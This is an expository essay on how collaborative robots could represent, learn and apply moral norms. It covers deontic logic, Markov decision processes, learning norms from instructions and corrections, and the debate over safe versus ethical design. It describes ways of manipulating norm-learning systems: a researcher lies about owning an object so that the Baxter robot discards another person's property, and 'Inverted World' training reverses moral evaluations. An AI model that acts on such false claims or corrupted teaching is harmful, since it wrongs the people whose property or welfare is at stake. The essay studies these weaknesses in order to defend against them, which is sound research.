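# How Collaborating Robots Acquire Moral Norms, Anticipate Violations and Prevent Them During a Task

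## Why a robot that works with people needs moral norms

A collaborating robot shares a task with people, such as handing tools to a mechanic, carrying goods through a warehouse where people also walk, or feeding a patient at home. It can finish its job and still wrong someone, for example by using a thing that belongs to somebody else or giving a patient a drug that no one has approved. Machine ethics is the study of how a machine could take such wrongs into account when it selects its actions. The field draws on robotics, the psychology of moral judgement and deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. A good deal of its work on robots in everyday settings comes from Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University.

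In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle (2014) build their case on an imagined robot that cares for a patient at home who can hardly move. The robot prepares food, feeds the patient, checks that the patient takes the prescribed medicine and alerts a remote health-care supervisor if the patient gets worse. It has a duty to keep the patient's pain as low as possible and a duty to get the supervisor's permission before giving any medication. One morning, the robot detects from the patient's face that the patient is in excruciating pain and offers help in finding a more comfortable position. The patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot calls the supervisor repeatedly but gets no answer because the wireless connection is down. According to the robot's stored information, the drug is appropriate here and has no medical side effects. The robot must either break the rule about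 permission or let the patient suffer needlessly.

Both duties are sensible, and the robot can fulfil both whenever the connection works. Scheutz and Malle suggest that a human carer in the same situation would probably consider how bad the pain is and whether the supervisor would accept an explanation afterwards. The robot they describe can't consider either. The story is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often such conflicts occur, but it shows how a robot can do exactly what its designers specified and be left with no acceptable action.

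### What a norm is

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of some community follow it (prevalence) and enough of them demand this of each other (normative demand). The context is whatever determines whether the norm applies: the place, the people and their roles, the objects, and the task.

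The demand condition separates norms from habits. Queuing for coffee is a norm because people demand it of each other, whereas putting milk in it is only a widespread preference. The definition doesn't require punishment, since a community might follow a norm so reliably that it never needs to punish anyone. The number of people who follow a norm and the number who demand it usually rise and fall together, but when customs change, people sometimes keep demanding what fewer and fewer of them do.

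Malle, Bello and Scheutz add a stricter requirement. To comply with a norm, rather than just happen to act in line with it, an agent must know that the community follows and demands the behaviour, and must try to follow the instruction for that reason. Most robots do not meet this requirement, even when they behave correctly.

Suppose a robot and a person cook dinner together in a shared flat. A built-in safety limit halts the robot's arm whenever a proximity sensor detects the person's hand too close. The designers had a norm in mind (do not injure people), but the robot has no representation of it and stops by reflex. The robot also follows a social norm of courtesy by waiting for the person to finish at the sink instead of reaching across. It follows a moral norm by leaving alone the eggs of a flatmate who has not offered them. Reaching across the sink is rude, but taking the eggs wrongs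 the flatmate, who will blame somebody for it. Moral norms here are those whose violation draws moral blame, typically because they protect people from harm or wrong. They are sometimes hard to distinguish from courtesy, but easier to distinguish from safety limits, because the robot cannot use a sensor reading to determine who owns the eggs.

### Moral competence and blame

Knowing norms is only part of what people expect of each other. Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide moral competence into five elements:

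1. A system of norms, which the agent applies according to context and updates as the community changes. It runs from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) up to values such as respect.
2. A moral vocabulary, meaning the concepts and words for norms, for violations and for responses to violations, such as blaming, excusing or forgiving.
3. Moral cognition and affect: detecting that an event violates a norm, judging the agent who caused it, and whatever emotion goes with that.
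4. Moral decision making and action, which they take to be ordinary decision making under the guidance and constraint of norms.
5. Moral communication: telling others what one thinks of their conduct, and explaining one's own.

The elements are ordered roughly from prerequisites to the abilities that build on them. An agent can have some without others. Young children, for instance, spot violations that they cannot yet avoid in their own plans, and a robot might flag wrongdoing without being fit to make moral decisions itself. Malle and Scheutz leave out consciousness and free will in any metaphysical sense. Their list describes what ordinary people look for in one another, and they think people will look for at least some of it in robots. They also propose a fairly bold hypothesis, that future users will treat a robot as a moral agent once it appears to have a norm system and at least one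 of the other four elements.

Malle and Scheutz describe blame as a way of regulating behaviour that gives the violator reasons not to do the same thing again. It can only work on a robot that takes the blame into account in its next choice. When people assign blame, they expect reasons that justify an intentional violation and causes that excuse an unintentional one. For example, if a woman called Sharon leaves a shop wearing a T-shirt she hasn't paid for, about 75 percent of people judge this to be intentional. If they then hear that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they have a reason for a deliberate act, but if they hear that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they have the cause of an accident.

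If the robot at the bedside gives the drug, it does so deliberately, so "the connection was down" is not an adequate answer. That explains why the robot had no permission, but not why it went ahead without it. "The pain was severe and the drug was harmless" is the right kind of answer, but the robot can give it truthfully only if those facts influenced its choice, which requires it to have recognised before acting that the action would break a norm. Anticipating a violation therefore lets the robot take an alternative if one exists, and otherwise helps it justify the action.

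Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) set out roughly this programme in *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*. They present what they call a first attempt at an action execution system that is meant to detect "some" norm violations. In a moral dilemma, where every available action violates a norm, the system should consult an ethical reasoner, a separate component that gives guidance on what to do. It should also store execution traces, which record what happened during a task, and any resulting states that might have violated norms, so that the robot can produce justifications. The system checks for violations in the Action Manager, the component of Scheutz's DIARC robot architecture that carries out action scripts step by step.

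### Whether safe design is enough

Not everyone agrees that robots should have moral norms, and the debate usually uses the categories in the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into their design. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a robot that avoids collisions. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and can reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. The dispute is over explicit agents, since hardly anyone objects to implicit ones and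 full agents are still speculative.

Scheutz (2016), in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, argues that implicit protection will always be incomplete, because designers can build in precautions only for situations they foresee, and people use robots in ways nobody foresaw. He gives two hypothetical examples that he considers likely enough. In one, a cat settles on a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, which starts up, and the cat leaps off and sprains an ankle. In the other, a warehouse delivery robot's safety feature stops it abruptly because a worker has come close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it and is injured. Scheutz then argues that any everyday decision involving several people can become morally charged, because varying who gets hurt by which option eventually produces a case where every option, including doing nothing, harms someone.

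Scheutz argues that patching a robot's rules is not enough, and that robots need explicit representations of norms and the ability to reason with them. If a robot has a rule to do action A in situation S, and A turns out to be wrong in S, the designer could add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check first. The robot might then do nothing, which can also be wrong, for example when it is beside a patient in pain. The designer could forbid inaction too and have the robot take the best remaining action. If none remains, the robot could choose the action with the highest utility, a number that rates outcomes against its goals, but nothing guarantees that this number reflects how serious a wrong is. The designer could add moral costs to the utility, but these would have to be weighed against ordinary costs. A robot might then call for help and wait beside a badly wounded person it could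 have carried to hospital, because carrying the person would use too much energy.

The argument shows that a list of forbidden actions leaves the robot stuck when every available action is on the list. It shows much less about how common the problem is, because even a trivial decision can become morally charged with enough freedom to invent the circumstances.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, challenge this generality. They argue that if every autonomous robot that might harm someone needs moral reasoning, then so do industrial robots. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, then so does every fridge and kettle with an internet connection, which they call untenable. They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but no one asks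 it to reason about ethics; its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable. Similarly, lives depend on Corti, a system that analyzes emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but the human operator makes the decisions.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead have engineers do what they have always done, which is add safety features or limit where people use a machine. Lift doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. The same approach works for unpredictable software. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not foresee its next move, but this did no harm because the program could only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that machine ethicists who only want to prevent harm should call their machines safe robots and drop the word "moral", which invites users to believe that the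 robot cares about them. They also call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan (2020), in *Making Moral Machines*, accept that most machines that could hurt someone, such as a kettle, need only be safe, but they deny that this is true of all machines. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm would not pull a drowning person out of a river. Safety also does not determine which patients a robotic triage nurse should treat first when there is too little medicine for everyone. And safety can conflict with other values. For example, a robot designed only for safety would try to make sure that a patient always takes the medication, even if the patient has decided not to. In such cases, they argue, the robot needs some way of weighing moral considerations if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

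The conflict between safety and a person's own wishes seems to matter most for robots that share a task. Fabio Fossa gives a starker example in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, in which eight researchers each answer the critique. A patient whose judgement is intact decides to stop eating and die, but the care robot keeps feeding the patient, gently and without causing physical injury. The robot meets the standards of safe design, yet many people would say that it is wronging the patient. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics cannot be reduced to safety, so it is hard to see how they could dismiss this case. They can, however, reply that the feeding should have remained under human control.

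Limiting the context works less well in homes than in board games. Formosa and Ryan report that Robbins has since developed the idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it avoids the trouble a humanoid robot at the sink would have with the people around it. Formosa and Ryan reply that the box for self-driving cars would have to exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, which would sacrifice much of the benefit. The difficulty is even greater for a robot that feeds and lifts a person, because that person has to be inside the box.

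Even the defenders of explicit agents, however, accept limits on the case for them. Alan Winfield, who builds experimental ethical robots, agrees with the critics that explicit agents are not inevitable, and noted in 2019 that the only ones were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Alejandro Rosas holds that the healthcare robots of that time could get by with implicit rules of the form "if the facts are these, do that", because their domain was narrow. Susan and Michael Anderson want to keep humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. Adam Poulsen thinks explicit ethical decisions should supplement safe design, never replace it. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the controls, for the sake of the user's independence, but locks the user out again when a collision is near. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, wrote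 that no cognitive architecture, evidently including his own, yet had even rudimentary moral competence.

In the bedside case, a critic could reasonably reply to Scheutz and Malle that someone should have written a better rule, such as giving one dose and logging it if the supervisor does not answer within ten minutes and the drug is on an approved list. This would solve the case without any moral reasoning by the robot. Scheutz would have to answer that nobody will have written a rule for the next conflict. Who is right depends on how often a particular robot meets conflicts in its job that its designers missed, and on whether its own reasoning would then do better than a cautious default such as stopping and fetching a person. Neither Scheutz nor his critics offer figures on this. The critics are probably right about a robot with one narrow task, but their position looks much harder to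 defend for a general helper in someone's home.

However, a robot that merely executes even the better rule cannot tell the supervisor which norm it set aside, or why, and it cannot notice that a new instruction conflicts with an old one. To do these things, the robot must store its norms in a form that it can inspect. Such a robot is more modest than the autonomous moral reasoner that van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to, and Formosa and Ryan admit that the line between implicit and explicit agents is unclear in marginal cases.

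### Writing norms down

A program can only check a norm that someone has put into a precise notation. The basic notation is deontic logic, which marks an action as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. One of these is enough to define the others. If $O(A)$ means that A is obligatory, then A is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory, written $O(\neg A)$, and permitted when it is not forbidden. Norms also differ in strength, and English has scales for this that run from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required". To capture this, Malle, Bello and Scheutz write a norm as $\mathbb{D}(A, C)$, a relation between an action A and a context C, with a value from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), where 0.5 means the action is permitted but optional. This combination of type and strength is the norm's deontic force.

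The robot also needs a model of its task to apply norms to its conduct over time. A state describes the relevant facts at one moment, for example that the patient is in pain, the connection is down and the robot has no permission. An action changes the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from the present state to a goal, such as "call the supervisor, get permission, give the drug". This plan fails at the first step if nobody answers. A policy is more robust because it specifies an action for each state, or for each history of states and actions.

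Policies matter most when outcomes are uncertain, and the usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s, a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each call to the supervisor has a 0.2 chance of getting through and that the supervisor always agrees. A policy of calling up to three times then obtains permission with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 0.49. The robot has to count its failed calls to follow this policy, so the count becomes part of the state. Solving the model normally means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

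One convenient way to put norms into such a model is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot violates one. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for giving unauthorised medication and 1 point for each minute of pain. The robot will then break the permission rule as soon as it predicts more than ten further minutes of pain. That may be the right policy, but the designer has settled a moral question by picking two numbers, possibly without noticing.

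The other way is to state the norm as a condition on the whole course of events in temporal logic, a language for such conditions. "Always p" is true if p holds at every step from now on. "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later step. "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point to an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that combines the two approaches by using norms written in temporal logic within a Markov decision process.

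The permission rule can be written as "no medication until permission". On the standard reading of "until", this is true only if permission eventually arrives, so if the connection never comes back, even a robot that keeps waiting has violated the rule. Logicians have a weaker "until" that drops this requirement, which is what the designer wants here. The duty to relieve pain might become "always, if the patient is in pain, then eventually the patient is not in pain". A robot satisfies that formula even if the pain ends next week, so a designer who wants it to end within an hour has to include that limit in the formula.

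## Norms that people state: instruction, revision and correction

A designer can write such formulas before a robot leaves the factory, but only the people concerned can decide who may borrow their tools or see their medical papers. They will tell the robot these rules in ordinary sentences, seldom list the exceptions, and change their minds later.

### From a sentence to a norm frame

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) give the example of a woman called Karli who tells an AI agent, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." Once she has children, she says, "You must share my health conditions with my children." The agent should act on what Karli wants now, which it can't determine from any one of these instructions alone.

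The agent stores each sentence as a norm frame, a record with separate slots for the context, the behaviour and the evaluation. The evaluation is "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible", so it captures the type of deontic force but not its strength. In plain words, the frame for Karli's second sentence looks like this:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | H is Karli's husband |
| Behaviour | The agent itself tells H about one of Karli's prescriptions |
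| Evaluation | Optional |

H is a variable rather than a name, so if Karli remarried and the agent learned of it, the permission would pass to her new husband, whether or not she had thought about that. The frame for her first sentence can leave the context empty, which means the norm always applies.

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, explain how a program fills in the frame from a sentence. A parser turns the sentence into logical statements about an event, who performs it and where. Many words are ambiguous, so the parser keeps several readings. In "You can run in the park", for example, "run" might refer to a flowing liquid. Hand-written rules then search the readings for the parts of a norm. A norm has to concern something an agent does, so the rules reject the reading about liquid and keep the one about a person running. The act fills the behaviour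 slot, and any place the speaker mentions fills the context slot.

The evaluation depends on the verb. "Must", "should", "ought to" and plain commands count as obligatory, "may" and "can" as optional, and "do not", "cannot" and "should not" as impermissible. "May" is taken to mean that the act is permitted but not required, since a speaker who thought it was a duty would presumably have said so. This mapping is crude. It gives "you should hold the door" the same evaluation as "you must get permission before giving medication". The scale from 0 to 1 proposed by Malle, Bello and Scheutz would distinguish the two. "Must" can also express mere practical necessity, as in "you must heat the oil first", and Olson and Forbus acknowledge this ambiguity.

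Olson and Forbus tested the rules on 100 short sentences that state a norm or a common practice and 135 that do neither. Some of the 135 were deliberately similar to the first group, such as a report that someone had yelled in a library. The program built a frame for all 100 and wrongly built one for 4 of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But the sentences were simple and the researchers wrote some of them, so the scores mainly show that the rules work on the patterns they were written for. Olson and Forbus say their largest problem is widening the coverage.

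A wish like Karli's is not a norm as Malle, Bello and Scheutz define the term, because no community follows or demands it. It seems to get its force from the norm that people decide who sees their medical records. This distinction matters later, when someone other than Karli gives the instructions.

### Which statement wins

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus distinguish what a person has stated from what the person presumably wants. Karli never said that her mother may not see her prescriptions. The agent infers this from the general ban and could be wrong, because Karli might be happy to tell her mother but never have thought to say so. The agent therefore keeps old statements unchanged when new ones arrive, records when each was made, and works out Karli's current wishes from all of them whenever it needs to.

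To compare two statements, the agent has to determine whether one behaviour is a special case of the other. Telling Karli's husband about a prescription counts as sharing her medical records only given the background fact that medical records include prescriptions. The agent also treats both "must" and "may" as permissions, because it uses norms only to stop actions it is already considering.

With that simplification, the order and the breadth of the statements settle every conflict. A permission prevails over a prohibition on the same act only if the person stated the permission later and it is no broader than the prohibition. Otherwise the prohibition wins. For Karli's three sentences, this gives the following results:

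| Act | After the ban | After the sentence about her husband | After the sentence about her children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her husband about a prescription | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Tell her husband about a health condition | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tell her children about a health condition | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Tell a colleague her birthday | Depends on the default | Depends on the default | Depends on the default |

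The two later sentences are narrower than the ban, so each makes an exception to it. If Karli had said the same things in the opposite order, the broader ban would have come last and cancelled both permissions, so even her children would get no answer.

The order of the statements makes no difference when the prohibition is narrower than the permission. If Karli says "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", the agent may share her records but may not tell her husband about her prescriptions. Order also makes no difference when the two statements only partly overlap. If Karli gives the same permission but says "Do not upset my husband", the agent may share her records unless doing so would upset him.

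Lawyers have maxims for resolving conflicts between norms: the later norm overrides the earlier one (*lex posterior*), the specific norm overrides the general one (*lex specialis*), and the norm from the higher authority overrides the one from the lower (*lex superior*). Software for groups of interacting agents often applies these maxims one after another. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) argue that the maxim about specificity is largely a distraction. For example, a cook can obey both "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" by cooking something else, so the specific norm doesn't need to override the general one.

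That calculus follows standard deontic logic, in which permission to share records means only that there is *some* acceptable way to share them. "You may share my medical records" therefore doesn't imply that sharing a prescription is acceptable. The 2026 version drops the standard semantics and allows that inference, which most listeners would make.

Karli's birthday isn't covered by anything she has said, so the answer depends on the default. Under what Olson and his co-authors call prohibitive closure, an act is forbidden unless the agent can derive a permission for it. Under permissive closure, an act is permitted unless the agent can derive a prohibition. They recommend the prohibitive default for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, and the permissive one for simple acts such as walking or sitting. A household robot that needed explicit permission for every movement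 would be useless, so it would presumably need both defaults, and someone would have to decide which one applies to each act.

The default also determines what happens when the agent's background knowledge has a gap. If nobody has entered the fact that medical records include prescriptions, Karli's ban doesn't cover her prescriptions. An agent with the prohibitive default will still keep them private, but one with the permissive default will disclose them to anyone who asks.

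This way of settling conflicts favours prohibition, which is sensible where silence does little harm but much less so for a robot with duties to speak up. Suppose a patient tells a care robot, "You must tell the nurse if my breathing gets worse", and a week later, annoyed by a visitor, says, "Don't talk about my health." The second instruction is later and broader, so it cancels the first. A human carer would probably ask whether the patient meant the nurse as well. Even without the second instruction, the first would not make the robot tell the nurse, because in this system an obligation only removes an obstacle to an act that some plan already contains.

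Olson and colleagues tested the approach on SocialBot, which is a dialogue agent on Microsoft Teams and not a robot. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic topics they like, and who may know. When another user asks about these likes, SocialBot answers only if it can derive a permission, and otherwise replies that it can't say. Collecting enough real conversations would have been slow, so the researchers built 1,536 artificial dialogues to cover the possible kinds of conflict. In each, one user states two likes and two norms, and a second user asks a question.

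In one dialogue, a user called Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He then says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates", and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is that SocialBot can't say. The ban applies only to Socrates but covers all drinks, while the permission applies to anyone but covers only juice. Neither rule falls entirely within the other, so the ban takes precedence where they overlap, even though the permission came later.

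SocialBot gave the correct answer in all 1,536 dialogues. Because the researchers had labelled the correct answers themselves, the score shows that the program carries out their theory, but not that people who had said these things would agree with the result. Some would surely say that the later remark about juice was meant to include Socrates. The test also covered only one action, sharing a preference, and SocialBot never had to weigh one person's norms against another's.

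### Learning ownership from corrections

People often state a norm only when a robot is about to break it. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system for this situation, which ran on Baxter, a two-armed robot. Its example is a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The remark contains a fact (the mug is Casey's), a ban on one act with one object, and a general rule, since Casey's ownership is the reason for the ban.

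The system separately stores the probability that each person owns each object, a list of bans and permissions for particular objects, and a set of general rules such as "do not throw away anything that someone owns". By default, it permits anything that no rule or ban forbids. The ownership probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can share an object.

When the robot is unsure who owns an object, it is equally unsure whether the rule applies. If the rule forbids throwing away owned things, and the robot is 75 percent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis and knows of no other possible owner, it assigns a value of 0.75 to the prohibition on discarding the wallet. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that value exceeds a threshold set by the user.

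The system can learn a rule from a single statement. It assumes that the speaker may have left out a condition, but not that the speaker meant something broader. For example, "Don't touch my stuff!" might mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it rarely means "Don't touch anybody's stuff". Before storing the rule, the system therefore looks for extra conditions that would keep the rule from forbidding things people have already allowed.

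People often give the robot only examples. Suppose someone forbids it to pick up block 2. If no existing rule covers this ban, the system starts from the broadest possible rule, "never pick up anything", and adds conditions about colour, place or owner. It looks for a rule that still covers block 2 but as few as possible of the blocks the robot is allowed to pick up. If someone permits an act that a rule wrongly forbids, the system adds an exception that removes as few of the known bans as possible. In one demonstration, Baxter was told not to pick up three blocks that had owners and was allowed to pick up one that had none. It then refused to pick up another owned block that nobody had mentioned.

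If the robot already knows the rule, a reprimand can tell it who owns an object. The system uses Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. Take some invented numbers. Before the reprimand, the robot puts the probability that a mug belongs to Alexis at 0.4 and the probability that it belongs to Blake at 0.25, and treats the two as independent. Its only relevant rule forbids throwing away owned things. The probability that throwing the mug away is forbidden is then the probability that at least one of them owns it, $1 - 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.55$. Now someone tells the robot that it must not throw the mug away:

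$$P(\text{Alexis owns it} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{Alexis owns it}) \, P(\text{Alexis owns it})}{P(\text{forbidden})} = \frac{1 \times 0.4}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

By the same calculation, the probability for Blake rises from 0.25 to about 0.45. If the mug is red and the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, the act was certain to be forbidden even before the reprimand. The denominator is then 1, and the probability for Alexis stays at 0.4, because the colour already explains the reprimand.

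The starting probabilities come from a statistical classifier that uses an object's position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. An explicit claim of ownership replaces the classifier's estimate. An unexpected reprimand is still ambiguous, since the robot might be wrong about the owner or might lack a rule. Ideally it would weigh both explanations together, but Tan and colleagues saw no principled way to estimate in advance how likely each possible rule is, so they use a heuristic. If the current rules get more than 10 percent of people's instructions wrong, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its estimate of who owns what.

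The system was first tested in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The system had to learn not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. When it knew all the owners and received a ban or a permission for every block, its rules correctly classified actions as allowed or forbidden 99.5 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 78.7 percent when it received instructions for only a quarter of the blocks, and to 76.1 percent when ownership was also uncertain. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3 percent of the time, so learning from a quarter of the blocks helped only moderately.

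In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and a simulated teacher corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that never learned. That is fast learning, but six wrong decisions in twenty would be a lot if the blocks were somebody's belongings. The Bayesian step did not improve the estimates of who owned what (89.7 percent correct with it and 90.4 percent without). Tan and colleagues attribute this to the test, which supplied the owners along with the bans. They report that the step works when the robot hears only the bans, but they give no figures, so its value is hard to judge.

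The trials on the physical robot were video demonstrations without success rates. In one, Baxter picks up a red object while clearing a workspace, and Xuan, one of the researchers, calls out, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter stops, then finishes the job without touching the other red objects, which it correctly infers are also Xuan's.

Later work has concentrated on identifying an object's owner. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) simulated a family of three with 34 household objects. They tested a simplified stand-in for Tan and colleagues' method that assigns each object to whoever used it last. It identified the owner correctly for every object that only one person used, but for only 60 percent of those that others sometimes borrowed and 11 percent of those that several people shared. Their system, which gives a language model the family's roles and the history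 of use and asks questions when it is unsure, identified the owners correctly 98.8 percent of the time.

However, it asked an average of 28.4 questions to do so, close to one per object, and was right only 57.4 percent of the time without them. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of how people teach household robots about their belongings, points out that a robot's questions may help it learn without reducing the user's effort. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) avoid questions by having a robot watch an office over a long period and infer owners from who handles what. When asked to go to a particular person's ball or backpack, their robot succeeded in at least nine of ten runs on each task. However, neither of these newer systems learns what a robot may do with an object once it knows the owner.

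Correction also remains important for agents built on language models. In tests with *NormGym* (2026), an environment with unfamiliar community norms, these agents learned from their own violations but not from watching others break or follow a norm. A robot with the same limitation would have to wrong someone, or start to, before learning an unstated norm.

### Whose instruction counts

So far the teacher has been honest and entitled to give the instruction. Another Baxter demonstration shows what happens when the teacher is not. After Xuan claims the red object, a second researcher, Jake, tells Baxter to throw it away. Baxter refuses and apologises. Jake then claims that the object is his alone and repeats the order, and Baxter throws it away. Tan and colleagues present this as evidence that the robot can tell one owner's norms from another's. It also means that a person can get Baxter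 to throw away Xuan's things by lying about who owns them.

The language-learning program of Olson and Forbus is no more selective about speakers. In their example, a bus driver says that passengers may eat on the bus, and a friend says that they should not. For each statement, the program assigns 0.9 of its belief to what the speaker says and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It then multiplies these values to combine the statements. It discards the 0.81 for both speakers being right, because they contradict each other. That leaves 0.09 for "optional", 0.09 for "impermissible" and 0.01 uncommitted, which the program rescales to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05 so that they add up to 1. The friend's statement therefore counts as much as the driver's, although the driver presumably has some authority over the bus. After the program adds statements from another friend, a stranger and a sign, "optional" and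 "impermissible" are still at about 0.47 each.

The legal maxim about higher authority would settle this in the driver's favour, but neither version of the later calculus uses it. In 2024, Olson and colleagues left lying speakers and merging different people's norms to future work, and their 2026 system still handles one person's norms at a time. SocialBot avoids the problem for personal information by consulting only statements from the person the information is about, so nobody else can grant themselves access to Karli's preferences. Deciding whose statements to follow is harder with a shared kitchen or a patient's medication, where several people have a legitimate say.

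Some instructions are bad no matter who gives them. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) describes a program with five principles that no teacher can change. Four prohibit harming an agent, treating anyone unfairly, hindering anyone's freedom and hindering anyone's access to resources. The fifth is a duty to help. The program treats what follows from these principles as knowledge and what people tell it as belief, and knowledge always overrides belief.

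If people keep telling the program that it is good to kick dogs, it sets up a hypothetical situation in which someone kicks a dog and checks whether its background facts imply that one agent is harming another. They do, because its knowledge base lists dogs as agents and kicking an agent as a form of harm. Kicking dogs therefore stays impermissible, however many people recommend it.

To test this, Olson and Forbus took descriptions of bad behaviour from psychological studies of moral development. Some described moral wrongs, such as hitting people, and others described breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers. They reversed every evaluation to create what they call the Inverted World, in which hitting people is a duty. They trained the program on this material, once with the five principles and once without, then tested it on 34 moral cases and 75 conventional ones.

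The program got all 34 moral cases wrong until it was given the principles, when it got 28 right. It still learned 74 of the 75 reversed conventions. The researchers wanted it to learn these, since a newcomer can reasonably adopt other people's table manners. The one it didn't learn was talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm.

All six failures were among the seven cases that fell under the duty to help. The program resisted the bad teaching in all 27 cases that fell under a prohibition. The difference arises because a ban on harming covers every specific way of harming, including kicking and stabbing, but a duty to help doesn't make every specific way of helping a duty. It doesn't imply, for example, a duty to share food with a particular person. If a teacher says, "You should not help someone that is injured", the program therefore has no grounds for rejecting it. This is a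 serious gap for a care robot, since much of the wrong it could do would be failing to help. Olson and Forbus suggest making the duties more specific, or having the program work out what would happen to the other person if it did nothing.

Fixed principles also conflict with the idea that a community's practice and demands make something a norm. Hitting people would be a norm in the Inverted World under Malle, Bello and Scheutz's definition, since its inhabitants demand it and presumably do it. Olson and Forbus accept this idea for conventions but hold that moral principles are valid whatever a community thinks. A designer who disagrees could still install the principles as a precaution, but would then need another basis for deciding who should choose them. Olson and Forbus chose the principles in this experiment, and where the psychological studies disagreed about whether a case was moral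 or conventional, they relabelled it to fit.

The protection also depends on the facts in the program's knowledge base. The researchers added missing concepts by hand, and the teachers in the Inverted World gave false evaluations but never false facts. A cleverer bad teacher would get around the principle against harm by telling the program that kicking doesn't hurt dogs. Jake's claim to the red object was a similar false statement of fact. A fixed ban on destroying other people's property would not have stopped Baxter, because after accepting Jake's claim, the robot no longer treated the object as Xuan's. Asking Xuan first would have been a better safeguard. A robot could do this at least whenever a new claim contradicts an earlier one and it is about to do something that it can't undo.

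## Norms inferred from surveys, observed behaviour and data

People state only a small part of what they expect of each other. Signs that spell out norms are rare, and *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* notes that spoken instructions may be even rarer. Designers could fill the gaps by surveying the community before the robot arrives, having the robot watch how people behave, or having a language model write rules from pictures and accident reports.

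### Asking people what a place allows

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes two online surveys. In one, 100 people each looked at four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a jogging path. Each person answered one of three questions for all four pictures: what is one allowed to do here, what is one not allowed to do, or what is one supposed to do? They had 60 seconds per picture to type whatever actions came to mind.

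Of those asked what is permitted in a library, 84 percent mentioned reading, 68 percent studying and 32 percent being quiet. The answers depended heavily on the place. The researchers listed the seven most common permissions for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, and only five actions appeared on more than one list.

Free recall understates how far people agree, since someone who doesn't think to type "being quiet" is unlikely to think a library forbids it. In the other survey, 360 people therefore saw the same pictures and answered yes or no to whether each of 14 actions was permissible in each scene. Seven actions came from the scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. For the library, the actions from other lists included eating from the beach, running from the jogging path and talking from the restaurant. People judged the library's own actions permissible 99 percent of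 the time and the others 43 percent. Across all scenes, the figures were 97.2 and 66.1 percent.

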